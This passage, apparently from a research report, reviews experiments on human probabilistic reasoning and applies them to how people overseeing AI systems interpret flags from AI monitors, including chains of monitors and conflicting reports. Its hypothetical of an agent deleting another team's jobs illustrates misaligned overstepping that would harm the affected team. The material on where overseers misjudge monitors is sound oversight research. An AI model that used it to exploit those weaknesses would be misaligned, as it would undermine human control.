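After the session, 20 of the 21 men described the same method. They multiplied the odds for a single ball by the difference between the numbers of red and blue balls, then by the informant's reliability. Eight also said they adjusted the result when they thought the informant was lying. Both multiplications are mistakes. A lead of five balls should raise the single-ball odds to the fifth power, because each ball is separate evidence. The table compares the results of this method, without the adjustment for lying, with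 the correct odds for the 95–5 urns.

| Informant's reliability | One ball: correct odds | One ball: men's method | 5–0 split: correct odds | 5–0 split: men's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 | 19 | 2,476,099 | 95 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 17.1 | 8,747 | 85.5 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 15.2 | 421 | 76 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 13.3 | 43 | 66.5 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 57 |

For the 5–0 split, the method gives odds that are 26,000 times too low when the informant is fully reliable and nine times too high when the informant is 60% reliable. Someone who always used this method would therefore look overcautious with a good informant and overconfident with a poor one. Somewhere between 70% and 80% reliability, the two errors cancel and the method happens to give the correct odds.

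The men also answered problems about a single ball. A programming error spoiled some of these, but 15 men had a full set, and they gave similar odds for a single ball and for a 3–2 split, which are equally strong evidence. The column for one ball is closer to AI monitoring, where an overseer usually has one report about one log. In that column, the method gives too much trust to any informant whose reliability is below 100%.

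Johnson suggested that this error could explain an earlier result by Kanarick, Huntington and Petersen (1969), whose participants paid too much for unreliable information. Someone who thinks a 60% reliable report provides 11 to 1 evidence will pay more for it than someone who knows it provides 1.4 to 1 evidence.

### How well each rule fits

Johnson compared each man's odds with the predictions of three rules: the correct rule, the simple multiplicative rule (the method the men described), and the derived multiplicative rule. The derived rule takes the odds the man gave for the same urns and the same split when the informant was fully reliable, however he reached them, and multiplies them by the informant's reliability. If he gave 40 to 1 for a 5–0 split from a fully reliable informant, the derived rule predicts 24 to 1 when the informant is 60% reliable.

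| Rule | Average correlation with the men's odds | Average share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 0.31 | 10.3% |
| Simple multiplicative rule | 0.65 | 44.4% |
| Derived multiplicative rule | 0.80 | 67.0% |

The derived rule fit some of the men much better than others, which these averages don't show. Its correlation was 0.99 for five of the men and below 0.6 for six others.

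The correct rule's low figure of 0.31 is also weaker evidence against it than it seems. Johnson gives a correlation of 0.46 between the correct odds and the simple rule's odds over the 60 problems. Recalculating it from the raw odds gives the same number, so he evidently didn't take logarithms first. On the raw scale, one problem dominates the result because its correct odds are 2.5 million to 1, about 42 times the next highest. The 0.31 therefore mostly reflects how the men answered that problem, and is a poor measure of how closely they followed the correct rule in the other 59. The derived rule also has an advantage, because it starts from each man's own answers and has to predict only how he uses the reliability.

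Johnson also ran a better test, using the logarithm of the ratio between a man's odds and a rule's odds. If the rule describes how people use reliability, this gap should stay about the same as reliability changes. The correct rule's gap changed steadily with reliability. Neither multiplicative rule's gap was significantly related to reliability, although the simple rule's gap did depend on the urns and the split. The derived rule's gap depended on none of these and averaged only 0.05 log units. A sample of 21 is too small to establish the exact rule, but it's reasonable to conclude that most of the men scaled their odds down roughly in proportion to reliability.

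Two earlier sets of experiments gave similar results. Kurt Snapper and Dennis Fryback (1971) gave people single items of data from a source of known reliability. According to Johnson, they proposed a multiplicative rule but did not check how well it or any alternative fitted the answers. In two experiments by Schum, DuCharme and DePitts (1971), participants saw the data themselves, but only in brief flashes, so they could not be sure what they had seen. They too were overconfident, especially about strong evidence. People can therefore make this error about their own eyesight as well as about an informant.

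### The alternative that people leave out

Snapper and Fryback were research assistants in Ward Edwards's laboratory at the University of Michigan, which was studying cascaded inference for NASA. *Progress Report No. 3* (Edwards, 1970), an annual report to the agency, summarizes a series of the laboratory's experiments in which a piece of data was evidence for an intermediate state, and that state was evidence for one of the final hypotheses.

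In the first experiment, people gave odds that were too extreme, whereas in earlier studies of one-step problems their odds were usually too cautious. The second experiment compared two-step problems with one-step problems that had the same correct likelihood ratios, from 5:4 to 4:1. People gave higher odds in the two-step problems, but in both kinds of problem their odds rose too slowly as the evidence became stronger.

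That comparison indicates that the extra step contributed an error of its own, and that Johnson's results don't come only from a reluctance to give certain numbers. People may dislike writing down extreme odds, and also odds so close to 1 to 1 that they seem to express no opinion. Their answers would then be too low when the correct odds were high and too high when the correct odds were low, whatever they thought of the informant. Wesley DuCharme found some support for this in the same laboratory, where people revised their odds correctly only up to about 10 to 1 in either direction. But such a habit should affect one-step and two-step problems equally when the correct answers are equal, and the two-step odds were higher.

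To look for the cause, the third experiment varied the probabilities of the less likely intermediate states, which changed the correct final odds. Almost no participants reacted. They seemed to pick the most likely state, work out the odds as though it were certain, and then hedge because it wasn't. The hedge ignored what would follow if another state were true.

For example, suppose a summary makes it 80% likely that an agent deleted another team's jobs and 20% likely that it only paused them. If it deleted them, the chance that it was acting harmfully is 90%. If pausing them would be nearly as bad, with an 80% chance of harm, the overall chance of harm is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 88%, so it matters little to the overseer which of the two happened. If pausing is routine, with a 10% chance of harm, the overall chance is 74%. An overseer who followed the best guess, that the agent deleted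 the jobs, would start from 90% and hedge by the same amount in both cases.

Johnson cites Steiger and Gettys (1972), who wrote about best-guess errors in multistage inference, for the shortcut. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) is also about this idea; Cameron Peterson worked in the Michigan laboratory. Johnson said that his multiplicative rule was not a best-guess strategy, but he concluded that his participants were ignoring the possibility that something other than the reported event had occurred, which is the same omission the Michigan group found.

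People seem to have little trouble with the individual steps. Edwards reports a further experiment in which a computer combined people's judgements of each step, and the results were close to correct.

### Odds and percentages

Most of these participants answered in odds, and the multiplicative rule produces much larger errors with odds than with probabilities. For example, suppose the 60% reliable informant reports a red ball from the 95–5 urns. If the ball really were red, there would be a 95% chance that the urn is mostly red. Multiplying this probability by the reliability gives 57%, just short of the correct 59%. Multiplying the equivalent odds of 19 to 1 by the reliability gives 11.4 to 1, or 92%.

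The correct probability is the sum of two parts, one for the case where the report is true and one for the case where it is false. Multiplying the probability by the reliability includes only the first part, so the result is always too low, sometimes badly. The same habit could therefore make people overconfident when they answer in odds and underconfident when they answer in percentages. Edwards mentions a related finding from one-step problems, that people's estimates are more conservative when they give probabilities than when they give odds.

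This calls for caution in applying the urn results to AI monitoring, since a dashboard is much more likely to show percentages than odds. It also makes the second Army study more valuable, because its participants gave probabilities and were still overconfident.

### Adding more stages

That study, which Johnson and Halpin describe briefly, varied the number of steps between the evidence and the conclusion. Eighteen enlisted men worked through a booklet of 24 problems, estimating the probability that an unidentified enemy division was air, armoured or mechanized. Some problems gave information about the division itself. Others gave information about one of its battalions, so the men had to reason from battalion to division, or about a company, so they had to reason from company to battalion to division. The three types of division were equally likely at the start, and Johnson and Halpin chose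 realistic probabilities for the links between levels.

With each additional step, the men's estimates became more extreme relative to the correct ones. The men took the intermediate steps into account, since they responded to the strength of both the original information and the links, but they underestimated how much the steps should reduce their certainty.

This is the most relevant of these experiments to the length of a chain of monitors, but Johnson and Halpin give only the direction of the result and refer to a separate technical paper for the details. Their summary has no averages or effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether the second step did as much harm as the first, or whether the error would level off in longer chains.

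An overseer who applied the multiplicative rule to the running example would multiply the flag's likelihood ratio of 18 by 0.9 for each stage after the monitor, because each of those stages is 90% reliable in Johnson's sense. Even if they then handled the 1% base rate correctly, their estimates would be as follows.

| Length of chain | Correct chance of harm | Chance of harm by the multiplicative rule |
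|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 2 stages | 5.6% | 14.1% |
| 3 stages | 3.5% | 12.8% |
| 4 stages | 2.6% | 11.7% |

The overseer's estimate is two and a half times too high with two stages and about four and a half times too high with four. These figures are extrapolated, since Johnson's informants had only one stage between the ball and the report. They do follow the same pattern as the unit-identification results, in which a person lowers their estimate at each stage, but by too little, so it is too high by a growing factor.

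### How far the results apply to AI monitoring

Some of these publications may describe the same experiment. In *Utilization of Reliability Measurements in Bayesian Inference* (Johnson, Cavanagh and colleagues, 1973), people judged two hypotheses from samples reported with a given reliability, made systematic errors and used specific shortcuts. This may well be the experiment Johnson published the next year. The Michigan report lists Snapper and Fryback's paper and separately describes an experiment in which the experimenter sometimes lied about the data, but it doesn't say whether the two are connected. People in that experiment also revised their odds by more than Bayes' rule allows. By 1977, the topic was established enough to have its own heading in a review of the field, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Behavioral Decision Theory*.

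The two Army studies analysed 39 men in total. Each man answered dozens of problems, so the averages for these men are fairly reliable, but we can't infer from them how common the error is among other people. All of the men were soldiers, and those in the urn experiment had scored above 110 on the Army's general aptitude test. Johnson found no relation between the men's performance and how much college mathematics they had taken, but with 21 men he could have missed a modest one.

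The men in the urn experiment didn't learn the correct answers until the end of the session. Someone who reviews AI monitors' flags for months might do better, especially if most of the flags turn out to be false alarms. But they would need to find out what happened in each case, which isn't always possible, as in the deleted-jobs incident.

The men's task was also unusually easy in some ways. They knew the contents of the urns and the reliability of the informant, and a single number described that reliability because the informants lied equally often about both colours. A monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate can be very different, so an overseer needs to know both rather than a single figure such as "90% reliable". If people overtrust a 60% reliable source even when they can see that number, giving an overseer the monitors' error rates may not be enough to prevent overtrust.

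In other respects the urn problems were harder than real monitoring, or at least stranger. An overseer who knows the computing cluster may notice that a summary makes no sense, but nobody can judge whether a report of a red ball sounds plausible. Schum and Martin complained that many conclusions about human bias rest on badly posed or very abstract problems, and Johnson wrote that his findings needed testing in more realistic tasks. Johnson also called the informants liars in his instructions, and people may discount a source that deceives them on purpose differently from a summarizer that sometimes makes mistakes.

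Finally, the men in the Army studies could ignore the prior odds and still get the right answer, because a coin toss chose the urn and the three types of division were equally likely. If 1% of the logs that monitors read are harmful, an overseer has to account for that low base rate as well as discount an unreliable report.

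## Experiments on base rates and the strength of evidence

Psychologists have used a game with poker chips to study how people combine a base rate with new evidence. In Ward Edwards's version, one urn has 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another has the reverse. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips from it, of which eight are red and four are blue. Edwards reported that most people put the chance that it was the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%. The correct answer is 97%, because each of the four surplus red chips multiplies the odds by 7/3.

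Psychologists ran dozens of these "bookbag-and-poker-chip" experiments between 1964 and 1973. Economists took up the design in 1980, when David Grether also introduced the equation that researchers now use to summarize the results:

$$\ln(\text{posterior odds}) = c\,\ln(\text{likelihood ratio}) + d\,\ln(\text{prior odds})$$

A person who follows Bayes' rule has c = 1 and d = 1. A c below 1 means conservatism, and a d below 1 means base-rate neglect. If c is 0.5, a person treats a likelihood ratio of 16 as if it were 4. Researchers can measure c on its own by making the two urns equally likely, since the log of the prior odds is then zero and d has no effect. The weights only describe people's answers and don't imply that people calculate logarithms.

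### Conservatism and base-rate neglect together

*Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* (Benjamin, 2019) pooled the results of these experiments. In 147 problems with equally likely urns, c was 0.20, or 0.38 in the experiments that paid people for accuracy. These figures are so low partly because people handle large samples badly. Kahneman and Tversky told people that a sample had four marked cards out of six, eight out of twelve, or forty out of sixty. The typical answers were 68%, 70% and 70%, but the correct ones were 80%, 94% and 99.9999%. People judged by the proportion of marked cards and almost ignored the number of cards in the sample.

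A single flag from a monitor is more like a single chip than a larger sample. For samples of one chip, Benjamin's average for c, the weight people give the evidence, was 0.70, or 0.86 with payment. The estimate for d, the weight they give the base rate, was 0.60, or 0.43 with payment, so payment did not improve people's use of the base rate.

It's tempting to think that these errors cancel, because a conservative person reacts too little and a person who neglects the base rate reacts too much. With rare events they usually don't. Take the monitor from the running example, whose flag has a likelihood ratio of 18, and an overseer with c = 0.8 and d = 0.4. At a base rate of 1%, the overseer's odds are

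$$18^{0.8}\times\left(\tfrac{1}{99}\right)^{0.4}\approx 10.1\times 0.159\approx 1.6$$

which is a 62% chance of harm instead of 15.4%. This overseer gives the flag too little weight, treating it as 10 to 1 evidence when it is 18 to 1. But they also treat the odds against harm as about 6 to 1 when they are 99 to 1, and that error is much larger.

Even an overseer who discounts the base rate and the flag equally will be too alarmed. With c and d both at 0.7, the overseer's estimate of the probability of harm is 23%. The base rate is stronger evidence against harm than the flag is for it, so shrinking both by the same proportion moves the estimate towards 50%.

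The next table applies Benjamin's estimates to the same flag.

| Weights | c | d | Belief after one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 15.4% |
| Illustrative overseer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 62% |
| One signal, all experiments | 0.70 | 0.60 | 32% |
| One signal, paid for accuracy | 0.86 | 0.43 | 62% |
| Signals one after another | 0.53 | 0.88 | 7.5% |

The last row comes from experiments in which people updated their estimate after each of several signals. They made much better use of the prior odds, and an overseer with these weights would be less alarmed than the evidence warrants. So whether an overseer is too alarmed or not alarmed enough could depend on whether the reports arrive one at a time.

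These beliefs are extrapolations, because the prior probabilities in chip experiments are rarely near 1% (Grether used a third, a half and two thirds), and d may not stay constant at priors that low. A reluctance to state extreme beliefs may also explain some of the apparent conservatism. It can't explain all of it, because people give different answers to problems with the same correct answer. Three red chips out of three are exactly as strong evidence as ten out of seventeen, since both have a surplus of three red chips, but participants in Griffin and Tversky's experiment were less confident with the larger sample.

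### When people drop the base rate

The best-known demonstration of base-rate neglect has the same structure as one monitor reading one log. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident. A witness identifies it as Green, and tests show that the witness gets each colour right 80% of the time. The chance that the cab was Green is 41%. When Maya Bar-Hillel gave this problem to high-school graduates, about 10% gave an answer close to this, and 36% answered 80%, the witness's reliability. According to Benjamin, researchers have replicated the result many times, including with 99% Blue cabs and 1% Green. If the witness is still right 80% of the time, the correct answer for that version is 3.9%.

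People use base rates when they have no other information. Kahneman and Tversky told one group of participants that a set of descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. When asked about someone drawn at random, with no description, participants gave the base rate. The base rate had little effect after they read a description of a man who liked carpentry and mathematical puzzles. On average, one group put the chance that such a man was an engineer at 50%, and the other put it at 55%. A description meant to give no information about the person's profession led to a median answer of 50% in both groups. Some later experiments replicated this last result, and others didn't.

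If that result carries over to monitoring, an uninformative report could still cause alarm. An overseer with d = 0.4 who reads such a report, with a likelihood ratio of 1, would raise their estimate from 1% to 14%. Even a clearance would raise it from 1% to 2.6%, when it should fall to 0.1%.

Bar-Hillel's explanation was that people rank information by how relevant it seems to the case. The witness's report seems more relevant than the colours of the city's cabs because it is about the particular cab. People used the base rate much more when the problem said that 85% of the cabs *in accidents* were Blue, which suggests that Blue drivers are dangerous. They also did so when the witness's evidence was less specific. In one version, the witness never saw the cab but remembered hearing an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have.

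On this account, people are likely to give too little weight to a base rate shown on a monitoring dashboard, because "1% of logs are harmful" describes logs in general, while the flag, with its explanation and quoted commands, describes one log. The share of flags on the same kind of task that prove correct might seem more relevant, though these experiments did not test that.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

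Using a single value of c means assuming that people discount weak and strong evidence alike. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested this with a much wider range of evidence strengths than earlier researchers had used. In almost all earlier experiments with one signal of this kind, the signal was right at least 60% of the time.

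Their 500 participants each saw one card from one of two decks. The green deck had more spades and the purple deck had more diamonds, and a computer chose between them with equal probability. Each participant gave the percentage chance that the card came from each deck. The researchers varied the mix of suits to produce 16 strengths of evidence, with likelihood ratios from 1.02 to about 20. The flag in the running example has a likelihood ratio of 18, near the top of that range. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made exact calculation difficult.

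Nearly everybody moved in the right direction, and people gave stronger answers to stronger evidence. But they reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. With S for the size of the log likelihood ratio, the average strength that people perceived was close to

$$\hat S = 0.88\,S^{0.76}$$

The weakest cards had more than twice the effect they should have had, and the strongest had about two thirds of it. On this curve, people give a probability of about 56.5% when the card justifies 55%, and about 88% when it justifies 95%. Overreaction changes to underreaction at 64%, or a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. At a likelihood ratio of 18, the curve is equivalent to c = 0.68, close to Benjamin's 0.70 for single signals.

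Augenblick and colleagues propose that people can easily see which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Knowing this, they shift their estimate towards a typical strength, so they overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. The errors should therefore be larger when estimates are less precise. They were larger in people whose answers were more erratic, in people who did worse on a short reasoning test, and in the earlier rounds of the experiment.

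A replication with another 500 people also varied the prior, so that the green deck had a probability of a half, a third or a quarter. The pattern held, with the crossover at 68%. Base-rate neglect was slight, with a weight on the prior of about 0.94, and it appeared only with strong evidence. (These priors are much less extreme than 1%.)

In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as they learned of each made or missed shot. There was no deck with known probabilities, so the researchers took the correct answers from a calculator based on past games. Fans gave first-quarter shots, which are weak evidence of who will win, about 1.6 times the proper weight, and fourth-quarter shots, which are strong evidence, less than two thirds of it. The fitted curve for this experiment crosses from overweighting to underweighting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so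 the crossover isn't always at 1.8. An overseer would have a crossover too, but nobody has measured it for reports from AI monitors.

Practice reduces some of these errors, but perhaps not by teaching people to reason better. Benjamin describes an experiment in which people saw the correct probability after each of 60 problems. They stopped being conservative, mostly within the first ten. But they then overreacted on a new kind of problem that untrained people tend to answer correctly, which suggests they had learned to give more extreme answers.

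### Does this explain over-reaction to chained reports?

People overreact to weak evidence, and a report from an unreliable source is usually weak evidence. This could explain why Johnson's soldiers trusted poor informants too much, and the direction of their errors is consistent with it. With the 60% reliable informant, the soldiers overshot most clearly on 3–2 splits, where the correct odds were always below 1.5 to 1, on the weak side of the crossover.

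The card curve predicts a much smaller error than the soldiers' own method produces. That informant's report of one red ball from the 95–5 urns justifies odds of 1.44 to 1. The card curve predicts an answer of 1.50 to 1, while the soldiers' method gives 11.4 to 1.

Edwards's comparison of one-step and two-step problems is also hard to explain this way. The correct likelihood ratios were the same in both, so if strength alone determined the error, people would not have given higher odds in the two-step problems. People may have a vaguer idea of strength in two-step problems and so shade further towards a typical value, but that would raise their odds at the weakest ratio, 5:4, and lower them at the strongest, 4:1. To give higher odds across the whole range, they would also have to assume a higher typical strength in two-step problems.

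Augenblick and colleagues assume that people's estimates of the strength of evidence are noisy but right on average, and they list systematically biased estimates as an exception. Multiplying the odds by the informant's reliability is a systematic bias, so they don't claim that their account covers it.

In the running example, the card curve would predict too little alarm in most chains. A "harmful" from the second stage has a likelihood ratio of 5.9, well above the crossover. An overseer who followed the curve but handled the base rate correctly would put the chance of harm at 3.8%, when the correct figure is 5.6%. The final report's likelihood ratio would fall to the crossover only after about six stages. With ten stages the overseer would overreact, but only slightly, putting the chance at 1.33% instead of 1.26%. The effect probably adds a little to overreaction when a source is very poor,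 but it can't be the main cause. The soldiers' failure to consider what would follow if the report were false is still a better explanation.

Overrating weak evidence may still waste an overseer's time. In a March 2023 version of the same paper, Augenblick and colleagues also let people buy signals, and participants bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. An overseer with the same habit would ask for several vague second opinions when one careful reading of the log would be more informative.

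### What averages hide

An average c of 0.7 and d of 0.6 could describe a typical person or a mixture of people who each do something quite different. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, set out to measure both errors in the same individuals. A small change in a single-number estimate could come from conservatism or from a stronger prior than the experimenter assumed, so they asked for whole distributions. In the main condition, 107 people drew a histogram of how likely each proportion of red chips in a bag was, saw four red chips and one blue, and drew it again. The shape of the second histogram shows how much the first one influenced it, and the height of its peak shows how much weight the person gave to the chips.

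About half of the participants ignored their own first histogram almost completely, and about half were conservative, but the two tendencies were barely related. The correlation between the weights a person gave to the prior and to the evidence was 0.04 after five chips and 0.18 after participants had seen as many more as they wanted. In a second experiment, where the researchers supplied the prior, it was 0.14. Samples of this size could easily miss a weak link, but a strong one is unlikely. An overseer's slowness to react to flags would therefore be very weak evidence about whether they take the base rate into account.

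Supplying the prior made people use it more. The share who ignored it fell to 39%, but only 3% gave it close to full weight. Some of that neglect may have been reasonable, because the researchers presented the prior as an earlier participant's opinion, which people might doubt.

Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, found an even sharper split. They gave one group an urn problem and another group a cab problem with identical numbers: a base rate of 25%, evidence that is right 80% of the time, and a correct answer of 57%. In the urn version, answers clustered at 25%, 50% and 80%, and averaged 52%, which is slightly too low. In the cab version, where the evidence was a witness's report, many more people answered 80%, the cluster at 50% almost vanished, and the average was too high. When the same people solved both problems, many answered with the base rate in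 the urn version and the witness's accuracy in the cab version.

Bordalo and colleagues argue that people attend to whichever feature of a problem stands out and answer with the number attached to it. They tested this by making features more or less noticeable. When they raised the reliability of the evidence, more people reported attending to it, and more people neglected the base rate. On this view, a change of wording can turn conservatism into base-rate neglect or the reverse, so neither is a fixed trait.

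This makes the earlier average of 62% ambiguous. The overseers might all believe something close to 62%, or about two thirds of them might answer 90%, the monitor's hit rate, while the rest stay at 1%. In the second case, some overseers would stop the agent at every flag and others would close every case, so whether a flag led to action would depend on who was on duty.

The change from urns to cabs also matters for monitoring because an AI monitor's verdict is much more like a witness's report than a coloured ball. If the wording has the same effect in monitoring, neglect of the base rate is the likelier error. This is a guess from one comparison, and an overseer may not be given the base rate and the reliability of the evidence, as the participants were.

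When the question mentioned only one hypothesis and not its alternative, many people simply multiplied the base rate by the likelihood. With the numbers above, that gives 20% instead of 57%. For the flag in the running example, it gives 0.9%, slightly less than the chance of harm before the monitor raised any flag. The product is the chance that the log is harmful and the monitor flags it, but these people never divided it by the total chance of a flag. Like the soldiers dealing with unreliable informants, they left out the other way the report could have come about.

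### Reports that arrive one after another

An overseer often learns about a case in instalments. For somebody who follows Bayes' rule, it makes no difference whether the reports come together or separately. For somebody with c and d below 1 it does, because each new belief becomes the prior for the next report, and the person discounts it again. If L₀ is the log of the original prior odds and L₁ and L₂ are the log likelihood ratios of two independent reports, the result is

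$$\ln(\text{posterior odds}) = cL_2 + cd\,L_1 + d^2L_0$$

Benjamin estimates d at 0.88 for this kind of experiment. At that value, the base rate keeps 77% of its proper weight after two reports, 53% after five and 28% after ten. Base-rate neglect that is mild at each step therefore becomes severe over many reports.

This assumes that people update in steps and don't go back to pool all the evidence. Benjamin tentatively concludes that this assumption is right. In one experiment, people who saw ten signals one at a time ended with different beliefs from people who saw the same ten in pairs or in fives. An overseer who reads a daily digest of flags could likewise form a different opinion from one who receives the same flags as they occur.

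Troutman and Shanteau (1977) found that people's estimates can change even when they receive no new information. After seeing two white beads, participants put the chance of one box at 69.9% on average. The experimenter then "drew" a sample of no beads and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9%, which corresponds to a d of about 0.84. If each of ten messages with no news had a similar effect, the estimate of an overseer with d = 0.88 would rise from 1% to 22%. Nobody has tested a run that long, and people might well learn to ignore empty messages after the first few.

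In several experiments that tracked individuals, between a third and a half of the participants did not change their estimate at all after a signal, even though they should have. Alexander Coutts concluded that these people accounted for the average conservatism in his data. Other researchers excluded such participants from their own data and still found that the rest reacted too little. For an overseer, not reacting at all could be more dangerous than mild conservatism, because someone who doesn't react to a flag won't investigate it.

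The equation also implies a recency effect: the later report counts for more because its weight is c, while the earlier report's is cd. Suppose two independent monitors, each with the error rates of the running example, read the same log, and one flags it while the other clears it. The correct chance of harm is 1.9% in either order. With Benjamin's sequential weights, the overseer's final estimate is 3.2% if the clearance comes last and 4.4% if the flag does. With the illustrative weights of 0.8 and 0.4, the estimates are 17% and 70%.

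Several experiments have found recency effects, and several others have found primacy effects, in which the earliest signals count for more than those in the middle. Base-rate neglect can't produce primacy. Benjamin attributes primacy to a form of confirmation bias in which people react less to evidence against what they already believe, so an early signal affects how they interpret later ones. In the usual experiment, one group sees mostly red chips and then mostly blue, while another group sees the reverse. This shows only which effect is stronger, and Benjamin found no experiment designed to measure both. If both effects are real, a report in the middle of a case counts least, such as a reviewer's correction that arrives after the first alarm and before the final summary.

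## Experiments with several reports that agree, conflict or share a source

A report about a log may rest partly or wholly on another report about the same log, whereas each chip in an urn experiment is a separate piece of evidence that a person can weigh without asking where the other chips came from. Psychologists have used invented witnesses, urns and fish to study how people treat such reports. In most of these experiments, people weighed each report mainly by how good it seemed on its own and gave too little thought to how it was connected to the others.

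### Twelve criminal cases, judged three ways

Schum and Martin tested people on the kind of testimony they had analysed mathematically. Twenty students at Rice University, none of whom had taken a college course in probability, spent five and a half weeks assessing the evidence in twelve invented felony cases. Each case was a written transcript with four to six main pieces of testimony, plus material on how credible each witness was. The students gave more than 16,000 numerical answers in total.

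An invented witness's testimony has no correct likelihood ratio, so Schum and Martin measured consistency instead. Each student assessed the same evidence in three ways, which ought to agree:

- Whole case: the student read everything and gave one likelihood ratio. "G-10" meant that the evidence was ten times as likely if the defendant was guilty as if the defendant was innocent.
- Witness by witness: the student gave one likelihood ratio for each main piece of testimony, and the researchers multiplied them. Where a witness's testimony was linked to an earlier witness's, the student had to keep the earlier testimony in mind.
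- Step by step: the student estimated the separate probabilities that go into the cascaded formula, such as the chance that a witness would place the defendant at the scene if the defendant was never there. Each student made 332 of these estimates, and the researchers combined them.

| Methods compared | Favoured the same side | Typical difference in strength when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Whole case and witness by witness | 55% | 2.5 times |
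| Whole case and step by step | 65% | 4.3 times |
| Witness by witness and step by step | 76% | 4.1 times |

Agreement of 55% is a poor result because most answers favoured guilt, so even unrelated sets of answers would have agreed more than half the time. The whole-case judgements were also the weakest. When a student's answer favoured guilt, it was typically 2 to 1 for the whole case, 5 to 1 witness by witness, and 10 to 1 step by step. Schum and Martin suggest that people may lose some of the evidence when they combine it in their heads, avoid large numbers, or discard items to make the job easier.

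The most striking errors came from the witness-by-witness judgements. At six points in the twelve cases, a witness contradicted the one before, and the two seemed equally credible. In 57 of the 120 resulting assessments, the student either gave the contradiction no weight or counted it as further support for the testimony it contradicted. On those same occasions, the student's own step-by-step estimates put the two witnesses on opposite sides. Schum and Martin call this a local primacy effect, because the earlier testimony sets a direction that the later one fails to reverse. (They report the two errors together, so we don't know how many of the 57 were the worse one.)

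Suppose an overseer makes one of these errors after one monitor flags a log and an equally good, independent monitor clears it. The overseer should put the chance of harm at 1.9%. Ignoring the clearance leaves the estimate at 15.4%, and counting it as a second flag raises the estimate to 76.6%.

The students also counted the same evidence twice. In four places, two witnesses of nearly equal credibility reported the same event. Schum and Martin plotted the weight each student gave the second witness against the weight that student gave the first. A slope of 1 means equal weights, and the four slopes were between 0.84 and 1.16. The slopes from the step-by-step estimates were between 0.17 and 0.66, so the second witness got less weight than the first in those estimates.

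In four other pairs, the witnesses reported different events, one of which made the other very likely. For example, one witness testified that the defendant was at the scene, and the next testified that the defendant's coat was there. The witness-by-witness slopes were again close to 1, and the step-by-step slopes were between 0.19 and 0.27. These low slopes are weaker evidence than they seem that people discounted the second witness. The step-by-step weights for the two witnesses had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.34, and a weak correlation flattens a slope even without any discounting.

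Schum and Martin credit the students with the improvement, since different estimates would have given different results in the formula. But the formula for a second witness starts from the doubt that remains after the first, so the students did not have to think of the discount themselves. The safest reading is that people can judge the individual links sensibly but need help combining them, as Edwards also found with a computer in the Michigan experiments.

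The cases included single witnesses whose testimony was up to three intermediate steps away from the question of guilt. The more steps there were, the less weight students gave the testimony, whether they judged it as one item or step by step. The soldiers who identified enemy divisions also made some allowance for extra steps, but too little. The court cases had no correct answers, so we can't tell whether the students' allowance was any better.

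### When a weaker witness agrees

Independent reports cause a different problem. Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, asked 60 American adults to imagine that petty cash was missing from a business and that five employees all said somebody had stolen it. When there has been no theft, each employee wrongly reports one 10% of the time. When there has been a theft, one employee, Chris, reports it 95% of the time, but the other four each report it only 15% of the time. A report from Chris therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, and a report from any of the others has a ratio of 1.5. Participants ranked five combinations of witnesses from most to least convincing.

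| Witnesses who report a theft | Likelihood ratio | Participants who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| Chris and Alan | 14.25 | 8 |
| Chris | 9.5 | 22 |
| Alan, Brad, David and Edward | 5.1 | 29 |
| Brad and David | 2.25 | 1 |
| Edward | 1.5 | 0 |

Only five people got the whole order right, although participants' average confidence in their ranking was 82%. Many answers fit a non-compensatory rule, in which one feature decides the ranking and other features can't outweigh it. Ranking by the number of witnesses, for example, would put the four weak witnesses first, as 29 people did. It would also put Chris, who was on his own, in a tie with Edward for last place, and 19 people ranked Chris last.

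Of the 22 people who put Chris first, 18 also ranked Brad and David together above Edward, who is exactly as reliable as each of them. The number of witnesses therefore mattered to those 18, even though choosing the most reliable witness would explain why all 22 put Chris first. Phillips and colleagues suggest that such people may be averaging the reports. Alan's report is weaker than Chris's, so adding it lowers the average even though it strengthens the case. Alternatively, people may have felt that Alan's agreement cast doubt on Chris.

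The numbers may have made Alan look worse than he is. A witness who notices 15% of thefts sounds useless, and people have to compare the 15% with the 10% to see that his report is evidence. They might judge a witness with rates of 60% and 40% more fairly, even though the likelihood ratio is the same.

Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch repeated the scenario in 2023, telling participants that the chance of theft was 50% before any report and asking them for probabilities. Estimates were about right for single witnesses but too low for witnesses who agreed. When weaker witnesses joined Chris, between 32% and 42% of participants lowered their estimate, depending on the comparison.

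In a 2025 follow-up, also titled *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, Phillips, Hahn and Pilditch presented the reports one at a time to 60 people and asked after each additional report whether a theft was now more likely, less likely or equally likely. Between 47% and 57% correctly answered "more likely", while 37% to 45% saw no change. Only 3% to 10% thought the new report made a theft less likely, so the idea that agreement weakens a case had almost disappeared. The direct question or the separate presentation may have helped, since both were new. Still, only 19 of the 60 people answered correctly all four times. The median estimate after Chris's report was 89.5%, and two further witnesses raised it only to 90%, when it should have reached 95.5%.

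In the overseer's case, Alan corresponds to a second monitor that reads the log itself, flags 15% of harmful logs and 10% of harmless ones, and makes errors independently of the first monitor. If it also flags the log in the running example, the chance of harm rises from 15.4% to 21.4%. An overseer who averaged the monitors' reliability would instead become less worried after the second flag.

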